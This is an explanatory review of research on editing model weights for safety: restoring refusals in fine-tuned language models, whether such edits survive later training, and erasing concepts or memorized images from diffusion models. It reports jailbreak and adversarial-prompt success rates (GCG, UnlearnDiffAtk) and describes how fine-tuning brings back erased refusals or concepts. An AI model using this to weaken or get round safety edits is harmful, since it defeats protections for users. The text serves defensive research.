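Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair this with a method called SPECTRA. It takes the refusal direction r from the model as it was before fine-tuning and writes it into the fine-tuned one:

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀΠW

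The matrix Π keeps only the directions in which W's output is strongest on harmful requests. An output h becomes h + α(r·Πh)r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and Π keeps only the first coordinate, an output of (5, 0) moves by 3α along r, while an output of (0, 5) doesn't change. This resembles conditional steering, except that the size of the change varies continuously instead of being switched on or off. In Llama 2, Π kept at least half of the 4,096 dimensions, so the filter was fairly broad.

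Chhabra and colleagues tested five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. One test was GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimized string to a harmful request. The edit cut the attack's success rate from 66% to 1% in the finance version of Gemma and from 31% to 6% in the medical version of Llama, but only from 62% to 47% in the finance version of Llama. The finance version of Gemma, whose safety improved the most, also lost 5 points on one reading test.

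False refusals of ordinary instructions rose by 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for ROSI and 61.9 for conditional steering in the same models. Chhabra and colleagues don't report how many harmful requests those two methods blocked, so the comparison may not be at equal strength. They describe preference training as the usual repair for such models but did not test it.

### Two comparisons with trained defenses

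A third method does come with fine-tuned baselines. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. They compared requests that differ in one word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model," and found attention heads that focus on the harmful word. They also found heads and MLP neurons that write along the refusal direction while the model answers. They then doubled the output weights of the top 3% of both kinds of head and, in some models, multiplied those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5.

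Switching off the detecting heads or the neurons weakened the output of the refusal heads much more than switching off random components, which is good evidence that these parts work together. After the edit, the average share of safe answers under GCG rose from 43% to about 70% across six models, even though the researchers optimized new attack strings against each edited model. Accuracy on four ability tests fell by about 2 points on average. Five of the six models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mistral 7B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 31.6% to 48.3%.

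The trained baselines were Circuit Breakers, which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content, and LAT, a form of adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 100 GCG prompts:

| Model | Original | Circuit Breakers | LAT | Weight scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 65 | 100 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 74 | not tested | 87 |

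Weight scaling matched one trained defense and beat the other. However, Circuit Breakers made Llama 3 less safe than no defense, which raises doubts about how well it was set up. The prompts may also have favored weight scaling. Mistral's score fell from 87% to 62% when the attack was optimized against the edited model. Chu and colleagues give no over-refusal or ability scores for the trained defenses and did not fine-tune the edited models further.

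More often, studies of weight edits leave out fine-tuning. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, omit it because it needs labeled answers and gradients, which puts it in a different class of data and compute requirements. They rescaled the 4% of weights in each matrix most associated with instructions to lie. When told to deceive the user, Llama-3.1-8B answered honestly in 31.0% of cases without intervention, 83.3% with a steering vector from the same questions, and 87.7% after the edit.

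The edit also held up better than steering when the order to lie came in single-turn formats that the examples had not covered. In Fierro and Roger's work on sycophancy, weight changes also generalized further than steering, but those changes came from gradient descent. This edit used no gradient descent, so something else must explain its advantage. One possible explanation is that the edit changed matrices throughout the model, while the steering acted on a single layer.

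### Safety edits made before further training

Abu Shairah and colleagues ran a small durability test on Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning it with LoRA on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. They also tried SafeLoRA, which restricts LoRA's changes to directions compatible with safety.

| Order of steps | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.8 |
| LoRA | 82.7 |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5 |
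| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6 |
| SafeLoRA | 95.5 |
| ROSI, then SafeLoRA | 100.0 |

The edit helped far more when applied before fine-tuning than after it. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that it moves the model to a region of weights where safety is harder to forget. A simpler possibility is that the edit strengthens refusals far more than a normal test can detect. The model refused nearly everything with or without the edit, but fine-tuning would then have to weaken the edited model's refusals more before it began to comply. LoRA also leaves the original matrices unchanged, so it could counteract the edit but not overwrite it.

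Amplifying safety that came from training can have a similar effect. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama 2 7B with DPO to refuse harmful requests and took the resulting weight change ΔW. They then enlarged its strongest part:

W′ = W + ΔW + α·P(ΔW)

Here W is the matrix before DPO, and P projects ΔW onto its six dominant output directions. With α at 1.25, the projected part becomes 2.25 times as large. With DPO alone, the attack success rate was zero before further training. The next table gives the rate, in percent, after training on five other datasets. In the last column, the researchers left the model unedited and mixed safety examples into the later training data.

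| Later training | DPO alone | DPO and LoX | DPO, later safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Dolly | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Alpaca, another instruction set | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Identity-shifting attack | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| Openly harmful examples | 63 | 9 | 57 |

Adding safety examples to the later training worked at least as well as the edit, except against openly harmful data, but developers who publish the weights don't control that training. The edit was also less reliable in other settings. It lowered attack success by only 3 points when Perin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Alpaca, and it made the identity-shifting attack more successful in a Llama model trained with about a third as much DPO data.

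More DPO training also helped safety last. Attack success started at zero in both models, but after arithmetic training it rose to 47% in the model trained on 22,500 DPO examples and to 11% in the one trained on 65,600. Safety can therefore last or be lost after fine-tuning as well as after edits.

### Brevity and suppressed refusal in five models

Glass and colleagues tested durability more broadly, using five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and two edits to the weights, one that shortened answers and one that suppressed refusal. They then trained all the weights of each edited model, either with SFT or with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the model's answers. Neither kind of training was meant to undo the edits.

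Refusal rates are in percent and answer lengths in tokens ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning):

| Model | Refusal: original | Edited | After SFT | After RL | Length: original | Edited | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
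| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On the preservation score from the first section, applied to refusal rates instead of answer lengths, the refusal edit averaged 0.31 after SFT (a 69% loss of its effect) and 0.98 after reinforcement learning (a 2% loss). Brevity scores averaged 0.73 after SFT and 1.03 after reinforcement learning. After SFT, the Llama models stayed brief, but SOLAR returned fully to its original length.

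Glass and colleagues also trained some unedited models, which allows a fairer comparison at the same stage of training. After SFT, the unedited models refused 94% of harmful requests and the edited ones 61%. This 33-point gap is 39% of the original gap, slightly more than the preservation score suggests. The comparison changes the result most for SOLAR. Its preservation score of −0.04 suggests that nothing was left of the edit, but SFT raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate to 79%, so the edit still made a 17-point difference.

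The same correction has the opposite effect for brevity. Reinforcement learning shortened the unedited models' answers to 95.9 tokens, which leaves a gap of 36.5 tokens, or 77% of the original gap. Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after SFT. Two Llama models wrote shorter answers after SFT than right after the edit, so SFT itself may have shortened them.

### How a behavior can return while the edit stays

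The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that SFT reversed the edit. To check this, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly each edited matrix writes along the steering direction d. They call the result the vector recovery ratio:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_after‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If a brevity edit raises the length of dᵀW from 10 to 15 and further training lowers it to 14.9, then ρ is −0.1/−5, or 2%. At 100%, the matrix would write along d as strongly as it did before the edit.

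The average over all 20 runs was 0.4%. Even for suppressed refusal after SFT, where most of the behavior had returned, it was 1.0%, and no run reached 2%. A second measure, the share of the edit that the whole training update canceled, averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. Across the runs, recovery of the behavior did not correlate significantly with ρ.

Relative to the original weights, the training update along d was 2.9 times as large as along a random direction, but it was nearly at right angles to what the edit had changed. The row dᵀW determines which inputs make the matrix write along d. Suppose this row was (2, 0), an edit reduced it to (0, 0), and training then made it (0, 0.04). The matrix can write along d again, but in response to the second input number instead of the first, so training has not restored the old pattern.

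A small change of this kind could still matter if the inputs that trigger it are large. Alternatively, refusal may now depend on other directions, which is closer to what Glass and colleagues suspect. They did not trace how the model now produces refusals or test whether the old direction still controls the recovered ones. They also measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, so changes elsewhere could have altered the inputs to those matrices.

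Other work makes such detours plausible. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned the neurons for a concept, such as place names, from small language models and then retrained them. The concept returned in other neurons that had already represented similar concepts. Chhabra and colleagues found a related effect in the opposite case, where fine-tuning had weakened refusal. In the medical Llama model, one layer's output along the refusal direction fell by about a quarter, almost entirely because its inputs from earlier layers had changed rather than its own weights.

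The training data probably helped refusal return. About 0.1% of the SFT examples (roughly 260 of 262,144) were refusals, and because the models had known how to refuse before the edit, a few examples may have been enough. By contrast, when edited facts decayed, the original answer often did not return, and the training data contained no examples of it. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades when training works against it, but they did not vary the number of refusals to test this. SOLAR's return to long answers is harder to explain, because the data contained few examples that directly opposed brevity.

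### Why the two training methods can't be ranked

Reinforcement learning preserved both behaviors better than SFT, but the two procedures also differed in data, length and learning rate. SFT trained on written answers, including refusals, for 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Reinforcement learning used prompts from another dataset and ran for about 420 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It also gave the model with suppressed refusal a weaker signal to start refusing again. The reward model scored harmful answers low, but a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward. Glass and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the gap to the training methods.

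How much a model forgets may still depend on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

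*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds more forgetting with SFT than with reinforcement learning. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning forgot less when the original distribution had several peaks, which is probably closer to a real language model. SFT could forget less when the distribution had a single peak. That is what one might expect in theory, because SFT spreads probability over every kind of answer in its data, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on a few. Both studies concern abilities from earlier training, and neither tested embedded edits.

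### The missing fine-tuned model

Glass and colleagues didn't test a model that had learned these behaviors through fine-tuning, so the 69% loss of effect could be a weakness of embedded steering, or any recent change might lose as much under the same SFT. The unedited models kept the refusals they had learned in ordinary safety training, but the SFT data supported those refusals and opposed the edit, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods.

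Results from other studies can't replace a direct comparison of edited and fine-tuned models. Guan and colleagues found that DPO kept 78% of its advantage on one attack after harmless fine-tuning, but their models, data and target behavior were different. A direct test would fine-tune the same five models until their answers averaged about 61 tokens, then give the edited and fine-tuned versions identical further training. If both became wordy again at the same rate, the later data would matter more than the method used to shorten the answers. If only the edited models did, the edit itself would be fragile, perhaps because it relies on a single direction while fine-tuning can spread a behavior over many.

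## Erasing a concept from an image generator

Researchers have given edited and fine-tuned image generators identical further training, a test that is missing for brevity in language models. The usual goal is concept erasure, which means changing a model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style or kind of content, such as nudity. Filtering the finished images would be simpler, but anyone with the model's weights can switch a filter off.

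The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024. Most tests of them, including recent ones, use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which are openly available and small by current standards.

### From a prompt to an image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often 50. At each step, a network called a U-Net predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts some of it. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

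The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector c, called an embedding. Two matrices then turn c into a key, k = W_k c, and a value, v = W_v c. Each region of the image has a query vector q, and the layer computes

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with (a₁, a₂, …) = softmax(q·k₁, q·k₂, …)

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With the prompt "a red car," the region where the car is forming takes most of its input from the value for "car." The other layers of the U-Net also help draw cars, even if the prompt never uses the word.

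### Three ways to erase a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, fine-tune the model away from the concept. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), needs only the concept's name. Let ε(x, c) be the noise that the original model predicts in a noisy image x with the prompt c, and ε(x) its prediction without a prompt. The difference between them is the pull of the concept on the image. ESD trains the new model to give this prediction when the prompt is c:

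ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

If one entry of the prediction is 1.0 without a prompt and 1.4 with "Van Gogh," the name adds 0.4. With η = 1, the training target is 0.4 below the unprompted value, or 0.6, so after training the name shifts the image in the opposite direction. The model generates its own noisy training images, and training takes 1,000 gradient steps.

The formula comes from asking for a new distribution of images, p(x)/p(c|x)^η, in which an image becomes less probable the more it looks like the concept. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of its logarithm is

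∇log p(x) − η[∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)]

and a diffusion model's noise predictions stand in for these gradients. ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the others.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without gradient descent. Their method, UCE, picks a replacement for each concept in a set E, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. It also takes a set P of concepts to preserve. If c* is the embedding of the replacement, the target output is v* = W_old c*. UCE looks for the matrix W that minimizes

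Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ

and therefore

W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

UCE replaces W_k and W_v in this way, which takes less than a minute. It solves nearly the same problem as MEMIT does for facts in language models. Unlike ROME, UCE needs no gradient descent to find its target values, so it is one of the clearest examples of a training-free edit.

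The third method, from Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, sets weights to zero. It works on the feed-forward layers, which process each region of the image separately:

1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat."
2. Generate images from both, starting from the same noise, and record the activations that enter the second matrix of each feed-forward layer.
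3. Score each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the activation it receives.
4. In each row of the matrix, take the few percent of weights that score highest with the concept. Keep on the list only those that score higher with the concept than without it.
5. Set to zero every weight that made the list in any of the first steps of denoising (usually ten).

Suppose that a weight of 0.5 receives activations of size 4 with the Van Gogh prompts and 1 without. It scores 2 with the prompts and 0.5 without, so it can be removed. A weight of 2 that receives activations of size 1 with the prompts and 1.5 without scores 2 and 3. It stays because it contributes more to images of ordinary cats. Chavhan and colleagues call the selected weights "skilled neurons," and they make up about 0.12% of the model's weights.

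### When the prompt doesn't name the concept

The effect of changing a model's cross-attention layers depends on the wording of the prompt. When ESD-x, which changes only those layers, was used to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared when the prompt named him, and other artists' styles were hardly affected. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. This wider effect is useful for erasing nudity, because a prompt can lead to a nude image without asking for one.

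I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, tests for this. Four studies have used it to compare UCE with ESD, and three of them also include pruning. Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, introduced P-ESD, which combines pruning with ESD's training objective. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, introduced FIA, which prunes for several concepts at once. The table shows by how many percent each method reduced nudity, according to an automatic detector:

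| Study | UCE | ESD | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues (UCE) | 49 | 64 | not tested |
| Chavhan and colleagues | 86 | 88 | 94 (ConceptPrune) |
| Yang and colleagues | 70 | 85 | 98 (P-ESD) |
| Deng and colleagues | 76 | 58 | 80 (ConceptPrune), 96 (FIA) |

The first two rows count images and the last two count exposed body parts, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, the ranking of UCE and ESD changes between studies. A pruned model did best in all three studies that included one, but developers of a pruning method ran each of those studies. ConceptPrune's result fell from 94% to 80% when another group tested it.

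In the original ESD experiments, raising the strength η from 1 to 10 removed 92% of nudity instead of 83%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

### What happens to other images

For objects, researchers erase one class at a time and check with an image classifier whether the model can still draw that class and nine others. These are average accuracies in percent:

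| Method | Erased class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ESD-u | 12.6 | 63.2 |
| UCE | 2.6 | 79.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 1.8 | about 80 |

The two training-free methods erased more and did less damage than ESD-u. When ESD-u erased French horns, accuracy on the other classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. But ESD-u changes the model more widely than other versions of ESD. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-x erases concepts effectively and mostly preserves the rest, so the results in the table reflect which parts of the model ESD-u changes as much as its use of gradient descent.

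The nudity experiments in the UCE study are a fairer comparison, because UCE and ESD-x changed the same kind of layer and removed about the same amount of nudity. On ordinary prompts, UCE's images differed less from the original model's (a perceptual difference of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x) and matched the prompts slightly better. This is reasonable evidence that the closed-form solution is more specific at equal strength, at least for this concept.

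ConceptPrune had the strongest effect on artistic styles of the three, but also did the most damage. The next table gives averages from Chavhan and colleagues over five artists. The similarity scores measure how well an image fits its prompt. FID compares generated images with real photographs, and lower is better.

| Method | Similarity, artist's prompts | Similarity, ordinary prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
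| None | 42.1 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 30.7 | 15.9 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 31.3 | 15.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 29.9 | 16.9 |

Chavhan and colleagues didn't try weaker pruning to match the other methods, so it's unclear whether ConceptPrune would still do more damage at the same level of erasure.

### Adversarial prompts

An erased model may still be able to draw the concept if somebody finds the right words. UnlearnDiffAtk, an automated attack, searches for small changes to a prompt that bring the concept back. Chavhan and colleagues report these success rates, in percent:

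| Erased concept | ESD | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 76.1 | 93.2 | 64.8 |
| Van Gogh's style | 32.0 | 94.0 | 2.0 |
| Four kinds of object (average) | 43.5 | 42.8 | 16.7 |

UCE redirects the embeddings of particular words, so an attack can look for other embeddings that still lead to the concept. ConceptPrune removes weights that help to draw the concept regardless of the prompt. It did best throughout, but an attack still succeeded about two times in three, which shows that the model kept much of what it had learned about nudity.

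Yang and colleagues looked for the reason why attacks work on ESD. They identified the neurons whose activity ESD had reduced most and found that adversarial prompts reactivated them. Their own method, P-ESD, gives every weight a number m and multiplies the weight by

1/(1 + e^(−10m))

All the m's start at 1, which makes this factor almost exactly 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the m's to minimize ESD's loss, without changing the weights. At the end, weights with a factor of 0.5 or less are set to zero and the rest return to their original values. Only about one weight in 100,000 is set to zero.

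The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the concept stayed erased:

| Concept and prompts | UCE | ESD | P-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary prompts | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 14 | 40 | 86 |
| Four kinds of object, ordinary prompts | 98 | 95 | 96 |
| Four kinds of object, UnlearnDiffAtk | 85 | 73 | 81 |

ESD and P-ESD have the same objective, change the same kinds of layer and use gradient descent. The main difference is that ESD can shift every weight a little, while P-ESD can only switch weights off. Since both methods use gradient training, avoiding it can't explain P-ESD's extra robustness against nudity attacks. That robustness may come from pruning or from stronger erasure, since P-ESD also did better on ordinary prompts. Image quality was no worse, with an FID (lower is better) of 13.60 for P-ESD and 14.32 for ESD.

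UCE resisted the attack slightly better than either trained method for erased objects, so closed-form edits are not always easy to bypass. However, UCE did badly on nudity and Van Gogh in both studies.

Pruning whole neurons was less precise than pruning single weights. When Yang and colleagues switched off the most affected neuron in each layer of an ESD model, nudity stayed erased for 87% of ordinary prompts, but FID rose to 17.31. A neuron often contributes to several concepts, so removing it affects them all.

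### Several concepts at once

ConceptPrune erases several concepts by removing every weight on any concept's list. Deng and colleagues found that this damages the model, because some weights respond to almost everything. FIA looks for these weights and keeps them.

FIA scores a weight much as ConceptPrune does, but also takes into account how closely the signal it carries matches the output it feeds. It compares prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table," and computes

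S = max(0, μ_c − μ_b − σ_b)

where μ_c and μ_b are the weight's average scores with and without the concept, and σ_b is the standard deviation without it. If a weight averages 5 with golf balls and 3 without, and σ_b is 1.5, then S is 0.5. If σ_b is 3, S is 0, because the difference could be noise. FIA favors weights with high values of S throughout the denoising process, then counts how many of the target concepts each selected weight responds to. If ten concepts have to go and the limit is half of them, FIA removes a weight that responds to two concepts but keeps one that responds to seven.

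Deng and colleagues erased five classes of object together and checked five others. In a separate test, they erased all ten. Classifier accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the similarity score for ordinary prompts, which was 31.42 in the original model:

| Method | Five erased classes | Five other classes | All ten erased | Ordinary prompts after erasing ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
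| ESD | 26.6 | 72.2 | 38.6 | 30.12 |
| UCE | 5.5 | 71.9 | 8.6 | 29.25 |
| ConceptPrune | 2.7 | 52.4 | 7.3 | 27.93 |
| FIA | 2.1 | 76.7 | 1.9 | 29.56 |

The two pruning methods erased the five classes about equally well but differed by 24 points on the other classes. That gap is much larger than the one between UCE and ESD, so the rule for choosing which weights to prune matters more here than the decision to prune.

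UCE erased up to 100 artists with little loss of image quality, but at 500 artists the FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4 and the images no longer matched their prompts. Deng and colleagues also expect image quality to decline when FIA has to remove hundreds of concepts.

### Neighbors, subclasses and stray colors

Erasing an object can affect related objects. ConceptPrune removed a few other dog breeds along with the English springer, for instance. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested for such effects with 5,056 prompts, which combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, as in "a small red metallic chair." A model that has erased "car" should no longer draw a red car but should still draw a red bus. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the object:

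| Method | How it works | Erased concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | Closed form | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | Closed form | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | Training and closed form | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Training | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| ESD | Training | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | Training | 34.4 | 53.3 |

The closed-form methods did better than the trained ones. UCE preserved 13 points more than ESD and also erased slightly more, and RECE did better than all three trained methods at both preserving and erasing. But every method lost at least a quarter of the images it should have preserved, and the concepts closest to the erased one were damaged most. In earlier tests with one simple prompt per object, UCE had seemed to do no damage.

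Erasing a broad concept also often left narrower ones intact. The models still drew cars after "vehicle" was erased, and across six categories, subclasses remained in more than 80% of cases. Erasing the subclasses one after another worked better than erasing them all together or erasing only the broad concept. Vasisht and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in language models that had learned to decline questions about rivers.

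Erasing an object also caused its attributes to appear on other objects. When a model with couches erased was prompted for a blue couch and a potted plant, it might draw a blue plant. Such errors were 17 to 26% more common than in the original model, and they occurred with both closed-form and trained methods.

### Where the families overlap

Many methods combine techniques from more than one family. P-ESD uses gradient descent to choose what to prune. MACE trains a LoRA for each concept and then merges them with a closed-form solution. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a closed-form update like UCE's in a way that also leaves many weights at zero.

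*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) computes its closed-form edit from activations recorded while the model denoises an image, rather than from text embeddings. This is meant to cover variations of a concept that the listed prompts leave out.

Methods with and without gradient training can change the same layers. UCE and ESD-x both change cross-attention, and they removed similar amounts of nudity. ESD-u and ConceptPrune change other layers and depend less on the wording of the prompt. But methods that change the same layers can still produce different results. When Yang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with UCE, ESD and P-ESD, all of which changed cross-attention, the style stayed erased for 28%, 84% and 100% of ordinary prompts, respectively.

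### Whether the concept returns

People who download an image generator often fine-tune it to draw a particular subject, such as their own dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether this brings erased concepts back. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods. Then they trained each model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, using one of three popular techniques:

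- DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures
- LoRA
- Custom Diffusion, which does the same job as DreamBooth but changes only selected parts of the model

The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced the erased concept, in percent, before the dog training and after it (averaged over the three techniques):

| Method | Guns | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (closed form) | 8 → 11 | 28 → 55 | 2 → 4 |
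| ESD | 2 → 13 | 44 → 47 | 2 → 8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 52 → 78 | 32 → 39 |
| SPM | 22 → 27 | 44 → 57 | 42 → 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 13 | 2 → 24 | 2 → 9 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 7 | 12 → 13 | 8 → 9 |
| SHACE | 0 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 3 |

All the methods except UCE, which is closed-form, use gradient descent. UCE's erasure weakened less than ESD's on guns and Van Gogh, but on nudity it weakened the most of any method. ESD's changed little on nudity, though it had left much of the nudity in place to begin with. The trained methods also differ widely, with increases on nudity ranging from 1 to 26 points. These results give no reason to think that closed-form erasure is generally more or less durable than trained erasure.

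A more likely explanation for ResAlign's small increases is that it simulates later fine-tuning during the erasure and trains the model to withstand it. SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, is also designed for durability. Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, was among the most effective methods at first but lost much of its effect on nudity, so a strong initial result is a poor guide to how long an erasure will last.

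Adversarial prompts gave similar results. For guns, the success rate of one attack rose from 20% to an average of 52% with ESD and from 36% to 49% with UCE. A second attack became less successful against ESD after the dog training, falling from 47% to 28%, which is hard to explain. The rates for guns and Van Gogh move in steps of 2 points, as they would with 50 prompts, so small differences in the table mean little.

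Li and colleagues didn't include a pruned model. Chavhan and colleagues describe pruning as permanent, but ordinary fine-tuning can make a pruned weight nonzero again, and pruned language models have relearned concepts in other neurons.

### Stable attention heads

To explain why concepts return, Li and colleagues looked at how fine-tuning changes attention heads. They fine-tuned the original model on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers, and recorded the output of each head along the way. For each head, they found the eight directions in which its output varied most, before and during training, and compared them:

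similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

The columns of U₀ and U are the eight directions before and during training, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The similarity is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. With a single direction instead of eight, a 60-degree turn would give 0.25. A head counts as stable if this similarity stays high and the size of its output hardly changes.

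After Li and colleagues fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. They conclude that an erasure shouldn't rely on stable heads, because later training tends to restore them. But the erasure may never have changed these heads much, and the distance after training doesn't show whether they had moved away and come back.

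SHACE tests the idea more directly. It erases a concept with an objective like ESD's but leaves the weights of the 30 most stable cross-attention heads unchanged. Li and colleagues also tried protecting other heads, or none. These are the rates at which guns appeared, in percent, before and after DreamBooth training:

| Protected heads | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
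| 30 most stable | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |
| 30 at random | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |

Protecting heads clearly helped, but on ordinary prompts it made little difference which heads were protected. Choosing the stable heads was better mainly because the erasure resisted adversarial prompts better from the start. The increase after DreamBooth was only slightly smaller than with random heads (6 points compared with 8). Restricting where the erasure can go seems to make it more durable, but there is weaker evidence for choosing the heads by their stability.

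The same protection helped ESD. After DreamBooth, guns appeared for 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 24%, with the same objective and gradient descent as before. All these tests used training data unrelated to the erased concept. Li and colleagues note that no current method of changing the weights, including SHACE, can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on pictures of it.

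## Removing memorized images and text by pruning or by training

Concept erasure removes a whole kind of image, but sometimes a developer only needs to remove one picture. Generative models can reproduce some of their training data almost exactly, which researchers call memorization. If the data are private or copyrighted, reproducing them causes legal and ethical problems. Removing a memorized photograph of a car should stop the model from copying that photograph without affecting its ability to draw cars.

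### Why pruning looked like the natural remedy

If a model kept each memorized item in a few neurons, a developer could delete those neurons to remove it. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that memorization in image classifiers often depended on a small set of neurons, sometimes scattered across layers. The paper also describes classifiers trained so that certain neurons were active only for particular examples. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on mislabeled training images, which a model can learn only by memorizing, from 100% to 0.1% on one dataset and from 99% to 3% on another. This shows that special training can confine memorization to a few neurons, but not that ordinary training does so.

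Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked for such neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored the weights of the feed-forward layers much as ConceptPrune does, comparing prompts that produce memorized images with an empty prompt. They drew ten sets of ten prompts from 500 known to produce memorized images. With each set, they identified about 1% of the feed-forward weights, and these selections overlapped heavily. Pruning the weights found with one set also reduced copying for the other prompts, while general image quality stayed close to the original model's. They concluded that memorized images share a compact subspace of the weights.

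They also made a model memorize new images by fine-tuning it on a collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. An automated search found copies of eight of these pictures before pruning and none afterward, a drop in the memorization rate from 8% to 0%. Eight pictures are a small sample, though, and because the search generated its images from prompts, it could not show whether the model would still produce the pictures from some other input.

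### Other inputs that lead to the same image

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to search for text embeddings that still produced the memorized image after a removal, including embeddings that match no real prompt. The search needs the original image and full access to the model, so it is mainly useful for checking whether a removal worked.

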